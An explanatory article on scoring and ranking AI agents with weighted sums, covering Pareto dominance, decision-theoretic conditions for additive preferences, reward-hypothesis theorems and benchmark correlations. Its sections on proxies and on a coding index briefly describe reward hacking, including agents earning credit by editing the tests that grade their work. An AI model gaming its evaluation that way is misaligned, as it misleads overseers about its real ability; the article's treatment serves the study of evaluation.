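# Weighted-sum scores for evaluating and selecting AI agents: when they suffice, where they fail, and when continued oversight does better

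## What does it mean to score an AI agent by a weighted sum?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out tasks, such as editing code in a repository, booking a flight, or answering a customer and issuing a refund. An agent can be good in one respect and bad in another, for example by finishing most of its tasks but breaking rules along the way. People who evaluate agents often still want a single number so that they can rank them. A common way to get one is to multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results.

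### The formula

A feature is one measured respect in which an evaluator judges an agent, such as task success, cost or safety. An agent's values on all the features, before anyone combines them, make up its score profile. Aggregation is any rule that turns a score profile, or several rankings, into one score or one ranking, and scalarisation is aggregation into a single number. The weighted sum, which the technical literature calls linear scalarisation, has the form

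S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where x₁ to xₖ are the agent's values on k features and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define a weight as the amount that one unit of value on a feature contributes to the total. They also require the weights to be positive and to sum to 1. The second requirement is only a convention, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order alone. Their example is a mine. The features are the kilos of each mineral that a way of running the mine is expected to yield, the weights are the prices per kilo, and S is the money the owner can expect. Here a market supplies the weights. No market quotes a price for safety in units of task success, so the evaluator of an AI agent usually has to choose one.

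The ratio between two weights determines how much gain on one feature makes up for a loss on the other. With a weight of 0.8 on task success and 0.2 on safety, a gain of 0.1 in success makes up for a loss of 0.4 in safety. This trade-off is the same whether the agent starts out almost perfectly safe or hardly safe at all. A higher value on any feature also raises the score, so an evaluator who includes cost has to reverse it first, for instance by giving it a minus sign.

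Take four imaginary agents, each with a value from 0 to 1 on task success and on safety:

| Agent | Task success | Safety | S at weights 0.5 / 0.5 | S at weights 0.8 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At equal weights, A and C tie for first place, although one is capable but unsafe and the other is safe but not capable. If the evaluator changes only the weights, to 0.8 and 0.2, A wins easily and C drops to last.

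### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. B dominates D because B has 0.5 on both features and D has 0.4, so B scores higher under any positive weights. If the weights sum to 1, the gap is always 0.1. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better on success and B is better on safety. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much each feature matters.

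The Pareto front is the set of agents that no available agent dominates. In the example, it consists of A, B and C. The front depends on which agents are available. Only B dominates D, so if B were withdrawn, D would join the front without having improved.

An agent can be on the front and still score badly. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, C scores 0.34 and D scores 0.40, so the weighted sum ranks D above C, even though another agent beats D on every feature and none beats C on every feature. C scores lower because it is very weak on the feature with most of the weight. B is also on the front, but because of the front's shape, no choice of weights puts it first.

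### Agents that act over many steps

The values in a score profile are usually averages. A success rate of 0.9 means that the agent completed nine in ten of the tasks it attempted. For agents that take many actions in a row, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) defines the average more exactly. It represents the agent by its policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. Each action is followed by a reward, a number for how good that step was. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return is the average return over all the ways the run could go.

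With several features, each step yields a list of rewards, called a reward vector, instead of one number. The policy then has one expected return for each feature, and these expected returns are its score profile. An evaluator could compute them first and weight them afterwards, or weight the rewards at every step and take the expected return of the result. Roijers and colleagues show that the two procedures agree:

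w · E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] = E[ Σ γᵗ (w · rₜ) ]

Here rₜ is the reward vector at step t, E is the average over possible runs, and the dot means "multiply feature by feature and add the results". The equation holds because multiplication by fixed weights distributes over sums, and an average is a kind of sum.

Suppose a run has two steps and no discounting. The first step brings rewards of (0, 3) on the two features, and the second brings (3, 0). With weights of one half each, the totals (3, 3) give a score of 3, and the separate steps give 1.5 + 1.5, which is also 3. If the score is instead the lower of the two features, the totals still give 3, but the separate steps give 0 + 0. Roijers and colleagues use the same two rewards to show that a more complicated non-linear rule fails in the same way.

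A developer who has chosen the weights can combine all the features into one reward at each step and then train the agent with any standard single-reward method. Most of those methods rely on rewards that add up over time, so they may not work with a non-linear rule. This computational convenience is a good reason to use weighted sums, but it does not show that the weights are right.

### Ranking, selecting and training

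People use the formula in three ways, and it has to be more accurate for some than for others. To rank agents, an evaluator computes S for a list of finished agents and sorts them, so every place in the order matters. To select an agent, a buyer needs only one to deploy, so only first place has to be right. The odd ranking of D above C would be a flaw in a published ranking for anyone who cares about safety, but it wouldn't matter to a buyer who is going to choose A anyway.

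Selection also works when the weights are not known in advance. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that has to balance commuters' time against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. Its planners can work out a set of policies beforehand that includes the best one for any price, then choose from the set once they know the current price.

In training, a program lets the agent act, computes its score, and adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, repeating this many times. If the score overrates some kind of behaviour, a ranking will put an agent in the wrong place, but training on the same score will tend to produce more of that behaviour, including kinds nobody had seen when choosing the weights.

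Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) state this difference mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what the evaluator values. They call it hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. One of their examples is a weighted sum. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy with weights (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the kitchen, never reverses the owner's order. A proxy with weights (1, 0, 0) does, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

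The robot has only eight possible policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some proxy differs from the true reward in more than scale and still never reverses its order. As the attic shows, this does not make every simple proxy safe. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a proxy that never reverses the true order must either match it exactly or give every policy the same score. Random choice allows policies that differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so any real disagreement about the weights reverses some pair. An evaluator with a list of twenty agents is in the finite case. A training program that can adjust behaviour by small degrees is much closer to the stochastic case.

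By this definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not training would ever come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues describe the definition as conservative. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines proxies that track the true goal under ordinary behaviour but can fail when an agent is trained on them. In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's total commute. When the self-driving cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When they are trained to maximize average speed, the correlation breaks down, and commutes end up worse than under human-like driving. The paper reports the same pattern in simulations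 of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in the training of a language model on human feedback. Because the proxies were already known to be hackable, these cases show how the failure happens but not how often. They also show that a good record on existing agents is weak evidence that a score is fit to train on.

### Scores in current use

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a ranking of coding agents by one number. Version 2.1 of the index, from November 2026, is the equal-weight average of three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. One has 132 tasks that require changes to real software projects, one has 66 tasks in a computer terminal, and one has 124 questions about how a body of code works. In the terms of the formula, the benchmark results are the features and each weight is one third. Because the benchmarks have equal weight regardless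 of their number of tasks, one terminal task counts as much as two software-change tasks. Each row of the ranking is an agent variant, a model together with particular software and settings, so the same model can appear several times.

Cost, running time and the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) appear beside the index but have no weight in it. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, a public results page, calls the index a "single headline metric" and warns that the agent with the higher score is not the best for every workflow. Equal weights are also a choice, and the company uses unequal ones in its ranking of general AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a set of scientific terminal tasks 15% of that ranking's total and a test of reasoning over long documents 5%.

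Other evaluations report more of an agent's profile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures twelve aspects of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It averages the first three groups into an overall score with equal weights, but leaves out safety because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a respectable average.

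The results for 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* resemble the imaginary table, with more columns. The agent ranked first for overall reliability completes 74.6% of its tasks. The third-ranked agent completes 80.0% and is slightly ahead on robustness and safety, but it is less consistent and its stated confidence is a poorer guide to whether it has succeeded, so neither agent dominates the other. The last-ranked agent completes 16.7% and is behind the leader on accuracy and all four groups, so no weights would give it a higher score than the leader.

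The order of the top agents therefore depends on the weights, and the first question about any weighted sum is whether it matches what the evaluator wants. The history of the coding index raises a second question, which is whether a score that matches at first will still do so after agents, or the training that shapes them, have responded to it. A fixed score is a scoring rule that the evaluator sets in advance and leaves unchanged while selecting, training or using agents. The coding index has not stayed fixed for long, as Artificial Analysis has published eight versions since May 2026. Some changes added harder tasks, and others defended against reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit without the ability that the task is supposed to measure, for example by editing the tests that grade its work.

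## What must an evaluator's preferences be like for a weighted sum to express them?

A weighted sum matches an evaluator's preferences if it ranks every pair of agents as the evaluator would. Whether any weights can do this depends on how the evaluator's concern for one feature interacts with the others. Economists and decision theorists worked out the conditions from the 1950s onwards, and reinforcement learning researchers have since extended them to agents that act over many steps.

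### When results are certain

Suppose for now that each agent produces the same score profile every time. A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if the evaluator's ranking of profiles that differ only in that group does not depend on the values of the other features. Consider an evaluator choosing between two equally safe agents, one faster and the other with more detailed logs. The evaluator prefers the faster agent if both are very safe, but the one with more detailed logs if both are unsafe, because someone will have to trace the damage. Speed and logs are then not preferentially independent of safety. No weighted sum can express these preferences, because it trades speed against logs at the same rate however safe the agents are.

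In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved what follows when features do not interact in this way. Suppose that at least three features matter, that every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest, and that preferences are continuous, so that a tiny change in a profile never makes it leap over clearly better ones. Then some function of the following form ranks the profiles as the evaluator does:

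V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₖ(xₖ)

Each v depends on one feature alone. With only two features, preferential independence requires little more than a consistent wish for more of each, and the proof needs a further condition. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) generalises Debreu's theorem. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* extends an additive form from two features to all of them if those two are "solvable". A feature is solvable if, whatever happens to the other features, some value of it makes up for the change exactly. Speed is not solvable for an evaluator who thinks that no gain in speed could make up for a leak of customers' data.

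The functions v₁ to vₖ may be curves, so the additive form is still not necessarily a weighted sum of the measured values. An evaluator may care more about raising safety from 0.1 to 0.2 than from 0.8 to 0.9. If V is the square root of task success plus the square root of safety, the four imaginary agents in the first table score 1.40 (A), 1.41 (B), 1.40 (C) and 1.26 (D). B comes first, but no weighted sum of the raw values can put it there. For a weighted sum, the evaluator must also trade features at a constant rate. If one profile is better than another, adding the same amount to the same feature of both must never reverse their order.

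The standard objection is that features often interact, as speed and logs do in the example. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, made these conditions a practical tool and describes how an analyst can check them by questioning the decision maker. If the conditions fail, choosing different features sometimes makes them hold.

### The lottery test

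Most agents do not give the same result every time. Consider two more imaginary agents, which score either 1 or 0 on success and on safety in each run. Agent E succeeds safely, (1, 1), or fails unsafely, (0, 0), with equal chance. Agent F succeeds unsafely, (1, 0), or fails safely, (0, 1), also with equal chance. Their expected weighted sums are:

E: ½(w₁ + w₂) + ½(0) = ½w₁ + ½w₂

F: ½(w₁) + ½(w₂) = ½w₁ + ½w₂

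Agents E and F get the same weighted score whatever the weights are. But a shop that needs refunds to be both correct and authorised can use half of E's refunds and none of F's.

Taking square roots first does not distinguish E from F. They have the same chances on each feature considered separately, so any sum of the form v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) has the same average for both. A non-linear rule applied to the two score profiles cannot distinguish them either, because both profiles are (0.5, 0.5), and these averages do not show which results occurred together on the same run.

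Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, used indifference between special pairs of gambles like these to define independence between features, a condition that decision analysts now call additive independence. It leads to an additive utility, where utility is a number for each outcome such that the evaluator prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. For two features the derivation takes one step. If the evaluator is indifferent between a coin toss over (x, y) and (0, 0) and a coin toss over (x, 0) and (0, y), whatever x and y are, then

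½u(x, y) + ½u(0, 0) = ½u(x, 0) + ½u(0, y)

so u(x, y) equals a function of x plus a function of y, minus a constant.

This condition is stronger than preferential independence. Suppose an evaluator's utility is success multiplied by safety. When outcomes are certain and both values are positive, the evaluator ranks profiles just as the additive rule log(success) + log(safety) would. But the same evaluator values E at 0.5 and F at 0, and so prefers E.

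Keeney and Raiffa also treat a middle case, in which the evaluator's attitude to gambles on one feature does not depend on the fixed level of the other. With each feature's own utility running from 0 to 1, the overall utility is then

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here k₁ is the value of full success without safety, and k₂ is the value of full safety without success. E has an expected utility of ½, and F has ½(k₁ + k₂). So k₁ + k₂ is below 1 for an evaluator who prefers E, and above 1 for one who prefers F because they are content with either success or safety. The last term disappears only when the evaluator is indifferent between E and F.

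In practice, people often want an agent's good qualities to occur together, which violates additive independence. Often the simplest repair is to add a third feature, the share of runs that are both successful and safe. E has 0.5 on this feature and F has 0, so a weighted sum that includes it can rank them correctly. To compute this share, the evaluator has to keep the results of individual runs, since the two averages don't determine it.

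### Harsanyi's theorem

Sometimes an evaluator has to combine the interests of several people, such as an agent's users, its operator and others whom its actions affect. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument that such interests should add up. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises, for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes:

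- The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which are consistency rules for choices under risk.
- Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a Pareto condition.

These premises imply that the overall ranking orders options by the sum of the individuals' utilities, given a suitable scale for each person. The theorem does not supply those scales. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten leaves that person's preferences unchanged but makes the person count ten times as much in the sum, so someone still has to compare different people's gains and losses.

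The Pareto condition already implies that the two lotteries in the lottery test are tied. Suppose the two numbers in each outcome of E and F represent how well two people fare. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 under either lottery and is therefore indifferent, so the Pareto condition makes the lotteries equally good overall. Someone who minds inequality may prefer E, because the two people always fare equally well under it, and would then have to reject the Pareto condition.

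In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the first premise instead. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible treatment, giving it to either is equally good overall. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to the first person outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. Defenders of the axioms can count fairness as part of the outcome, but then a list of what each person received no longer describes everything that matters.

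Amartya Sen also questioned whether the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. Another objection to Harsanyi's conclusion, from Sen and John Weymark, is that the theorem's utilities come from rankings of lotteries and need not measure well-being. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the theorem's weighted sum adds those square roots instead of well-being itself. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the word "well-being" did not refer to any one exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one.

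That defence does not carry over easily to AI agents, because success rates and dollar costs already have scales. If features replace people, the theorem supports adding up some utility of each feature. A weighted sum of the measured values requires the further assumption that each utility rises in proportion to the measured value.

### Goals for agents that act over many steps

A developer who trains an agent usually expresses a goal as a stream of rewards. The reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward, holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one such stream. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what preferences must be like for this to be true. They consider preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions.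 Their first four axioms are the usual ones of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the evaluator can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Independence: P is at least as good as Q exactly when a mixture of P and R is at least as good as the same mixture of Q and R.
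- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

Independence here concerns the mixing of lotteries, not whether features interact. In their history of the condition, Fishburn and Wakker call it the most central idea in risk theory since the mid-twentieth century and count Keeney and Raiffa's decision analysis among the methods that depend on it.

The four axioms guarantee a utility for every whole history. A developer could then reward each step by the change in utility it brings, but an agent might need to remember its entire past to compute that reward. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. When the same step t comes before two different histories, it must multiply the difference in value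 between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends on t alone. Utility then satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is step t followed by history h. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and they have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Some reasonable-looking goals violate the axioms. Suppose an evaluator wants as much task reward as possible, provided that the expected safety reward is not negative. Option P has expected rewards of (1, 0) on task and safety, and option Q has (3, −1). The evaluator prefers P because Q breaks the constraint. Mixing each option half and half with a cautious option R, which has (0, 1), gives (0.5, 0.5) for P and (1.5, 0) for Q. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the evaluator now prefers the one containing Q. This reversal violates independence. Bowling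 and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

An evaluator could keep the constraint and give up independence. Bowling and colleagues argue that such a goal also breaks a rule that is harder to reject. Under that rule, what an agent should do after a given history does not depend on histories that could have happened but did not. A constraint on averages can permit a risky action in one run because the agent would have been cautious in another.

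*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent can take, and proves that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent visits two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. A policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in the two states. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both is optimal too. The reward cannot express a requirement that links the two choices, much as a weighted sum cannot express one that links success and safety.

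Such tasks also arise outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, in environments with only a few states and actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise. Adding information to the state can make a task expressible. In the example, having the second state record which action the agent took in the first is enough.

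### When one reward can replace several

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an exact condition for tasks with several features. There are k reward functions R₁ to Rₖ, and J₁(π) to Jₖ(π) are the expected returns of policy π on them. An objective is any rule that uses these returns to rank all policies. The question is whether one Markov reward R, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, produces the same ranking. Their theorem is that if any such R exists, then for some weights the reward

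w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

produces that ranking too. The converse follows from the equation of Roijers and colleagues, by which weighting the rewards at each step gives the weighted sum of the expected returns. So one Markov reward can express the objective if and only if the objective ranks policies by a weighted sum. The theorem allows negative weights, and an evaluator who wants more of every feature has to rule them out separately.

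The proof starts with a list m(π) for each policy π, which gives the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. For any Markov reward R, the policy's expected return is R · m(π), the sum over all states and actions of the reward multiplied by the corresponding entry in the list. Expected return is therefore a linear function of m(π) for every Markov reward.

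Now suppose that R produces the objective's ranking. Two policies with the same values of J₁ to Jₖ must tie, because the ranking depends only on those values, so they have the same expected return under R. If a policy gives every action some probability, its list m(π) can change slightly in any direction in which the lists of policies can differ. Therefore, any change in m(π) that does not change J₁ to Jₖ does not change the return under R either. Since all of these are linear functions of m(π), a standard result in linear algebra implies that the return under R is a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ plus a constant, and the constant does not affect the ranking.

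Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to Harsanyi's, with reward functions in place of people. They use the theorem to show that, except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward can express a strict order of priority among features, a ranking by each policy's worst feature, or a rule that maximises one feature once another has reached a threshold. One degenerate case is a ranking by the worst feature when the same feature is always the worst, which a single reward can express.

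The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, and a reward can rank the right policy first while misranking others. Skalse and Abate insist on the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. The theorem also applies only to objectives that depend on expected returns. It doesn't cover an evaluator who prefers E to F, since the two agents have the same expected returns. A single reward can express that preference if the state records what has happened so far and the reward gives 1 at the end of any run that was both successful and safe.

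### Is scalar reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities, including perception, language and social skill, could arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. For example, to avoid hunger, a squirrel has to identify nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other animals from stealing them. The paper distinguishes this proposal from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals that rewards can express. But it also says that a scalar reward, a single number at each step, can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and risk-averse utilities.

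Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations are too narrow a class because a linear weighting cannot reach some of the best trade-offs. They add that no scalar can represent a lexicographic preference, which ranks options by one feature and uses the next only to break ties. The claim about lexicographic preferences is correct when features vary continuously, but for a finite list of agents, a large enough weight on the first feature gives the lexicographic order.

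Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They also consider whether an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution selects for reproduction but produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. But they think designing the separate rewards directly is more practical.

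Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one: that some single number expresses what the evaluator wants, and that a weighted sum of the features the evaluator has already measured is that number. The table compares the two claims for four goals. A run score is any number that the evaluator assigns to a whole run and then averages over runs.

| What the evaluator wants | Can a run score express it? | Can a weighted sum of average success and safety? |
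|---|---|---|
| A constant trade-off between success and safety | Yes | Yes |
| Success and safety with diminishing value on each run | Yes | No |
| Success and safety together on the same run | Yes | No |
| The lower of the two averages to be as high as possible | No | No |

Even a run score can't express the last goal, which ranks agents by the lower of their average success and average safety, because that goal can rank a mixture of two agents above both of them. An agent that always succeeds unsafely has averages of (1, 0), and one that always fails safely has (0, 1), so the lower average is 0 for each. Tossing a coin before every run to choose between them gives (0.5, 0.5), which raises the lower average to 0.5. But a mixture's average run score always lies between those of its parts, so it can't exceed both.

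Silver and colleagues' claim about risk aversion depends on the same distinction. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible paths in the same order, the return of one must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. No Markov reward can therefore express standard risk-averse utilities, such as the logarithm of the return. This means a developer cannot produce such risk aversion by adjusting the reward for each state and action. The result does not refute Silver and colleagues' claim, because they let the environment compute rewards from the whole history.

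So Silver and colleagues can defend the first claim for a wide range of goals, but Vamplew and colleagues are right that the second does not follow from it. They also point out that a suitable scalar may exist even if no one can write it down. They add that separate rewards let an agent prepare for changes in the weights, as the public transport planners do for changes in the price of pollution credits.

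## When do the exact weights hardly affect the ranking?

An evaluator whose preferences fit a weighted sum still has to choose the weights, usually without a market price to guide the choice. A rough choice is often good enough. If agents that do well on one feature tend to do well on the others, very different weights produce nearly the same ranking.

### Pairs that all positive weights rank the same way

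If one agent dominates another, it scores higher under any positive weights. How often this happens depends on the number of features and how strongly they correlate. If the features are independent, the first of two randomly chosen agents is better on any given feature with probability ½, and on all k features with probability 1/2ᵏ. The second is equally likely to be better on all k, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2/2ᵏ. That is half of all pairs with two features and 1 in 512 with ten. But if ten normally distributed features all correlate with one another at 0.7, one agent dominates the other in about a third of pairs.

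When neither agent dominates, their order changes at a particular weight, and the evaluator only needs to know whether their own weight is above or below it. In the table of four imaginary agents, A beats B whenever the weight on task success is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who can't decide between 0.5 and 0.8 can still be sure they prefer A to B.

### Equal weights in psychology

Psychologists studied rough weights in the 1970s because they wanted to predict outcomes such as a student's grades from a few test scores and ratings. The standard method was regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. Robyn Dawes (1979) compared regression with cruder methods in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. One gave every standardised feature the same weight. Another chose the sizes of the weights at random but kept their signs, so that each feature still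 counted in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of the data sets. The regression column covers only cases that were not used to fit the weights.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
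| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat regression in two of the three rows. *Unit Weighting Schemes for Decision Making*, by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth (1975), explains how this can happen. Regression weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample, which equal weights avoid because they aren't fitted to data. If the features also correlate with one another, equal weights lose little accuracy even when the best weights are unequal.

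Howard Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much explained variance is lost by using equal weights. Suppose the features are standardised and uncorrelated, and each one's best weight is drawn uniformly from between 0.25 and 0.75. An analyst who uses 0.5 for every feature loses explained variance equal to the sum of the squared errors in the weights. Each squared error averages 1/48, so the expected loss with k features is k/48, or about 6% of the variance with three features. (Wainer's paper gives k/96, half this figure.) The result depends heavily on the assumed range, which excludes any feature that deserves zero or negative weight. The range also limits the result to a few features, because three uncorrelated features with weights this large already explain about 81% of the variance on average.

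In these studies, people had already chosen sensible features and knew whether higher or lower values of each were better. Dawes thought this was the part that required human skill. The psychologists could also check their predictions against an outcome. Evaluators of AI agents often have no such outcome, so it is useful for them to ask how much the results from two sets of weights can differ.

### How far two weightings can disagree

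Suppose there are k features, each standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the agents (a choice of scale that has its own consequences), and every pair of features has the same correlation r. Let S be a weighted sum of the features whose weights add up to 1, and let Q be the sum of its squared weights. Let S₀ be the score that gives every feature weight 1/k.

The variance of S has two parts. Each feature contributes its squared weight, which gives Q in total. Each pair of different features contributes r times the product of their weights, and because the weights sum to 1, those products add up to 1 − Q. So

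Var(S) = Q + r(1 − Q) = (1 − r)Q + r

For equal weights Q is 1/k, which gives Var(S₀) = (1 − r)/k + r. The covariance of any single feature with S₀ is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is the same number written differently. Since S is an average of the features, its covariance with S₀ is that number too. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(S, S₀) = √[ ((1 − r)/k + r) / ((1 − r)Q + r) ]

With ten features, Q is 0.2 if one feature has 40% of the weight and the other nine share the rest equally. It is also 0.2 if the evaluator ignores five features and weights the other five equally. The table shows how closely a score with Q = 0.2 follows the equal-weight score. The third column gives the share of pairs of agents that the two scores put in opposite orders, which is arccos(ρ)/π for normally distributed scores with correlation ρ. The last column is for an evaluator who uses only one feature.

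| Correlation r between features | Correlation with equal weights, Q = 0.2 | Pairs in opposite orders, Q = 0.2 | Correlation with equal weights, one feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 25% | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 13% | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 6% | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 3% | 0.95 |

At r = 0.7, dropping half the features could reverse the order of only about one pair of agents in sixteen. If the features trade off against each other, r is negative, and scores computed with different weights can agree very poorly. Across the four imaginary agents, for example, success and safety correlate at −0.88, and the scores at weights 0.5/0.5 and 0.8/0.2 correlate at only 0.38.

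A correlation of 0.98 is better evidence that the overall order of a long ranking is stable than that the same agent would stay first. The reversals are mostly between agents with close scores, and a buyer usually chooses among the few agents at the top, where scores are closest.

### How correlated are AI benchmarks?

The evidence so far suggests that AI benchmark scores are highly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. The benchmarks cover science questions, physics, coding, long documents and following instructions, and four "economic" ones imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, and the average rank correlation is 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted combination that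 captures the most variation between models, accounts for 79.4% of the variance in scores.

If every pair of the twelve benchmarks had the same correlation r, the formula gives an r of about 0.775 for a first component of 79.4%. A ranking on any one benchmark would then correlate at 0.89 with the equal-weight average of all twelve. Zhu also mentions a related index built from benchmark scores, in which removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination (test questions leaked into training data) left a ranking that correlated at 0.998 with the original.

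One reason for such high correlations is that newer models are better at nearly everything. One of the tests Zhu fixed in advance measured how much of the common factor remained after adjusting every score for release date. The first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points missed the threshold of 15, so the test failed. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so it includes both a large effect of date and none. With one row per base model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points. Buyers usually compare models released at about the same time, so the correlation among the models they consider may be lower than across the whole leaderboard.

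Zhu's prediction that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the date adjustment also failed, by the rule set in advance. Still, these benchmarks are not quite interchangeable with the rest. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, their plain average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The improvement appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore leaves out some structure, but little compared with what it captures.

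Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a similar pattern among more than 4,000 openly available models. They compared six possible structures behind the models' answers to individual questions. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers with the lowest error, though its lead over simpler structures was small. They also found that gains from greater model size on one benchmark can accompany losses on another.

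### An index of general capability

If benchmarks mostly share one factor, an evaluator can try to estimate that factor directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, αᵦ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Nobody picks weights, and two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

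The resulting capability estimate is informative about more than the benchmarks that went into it. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. A straight-line fit from the capability estimate explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Fits from single benchmarks explained a median of 62%, across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

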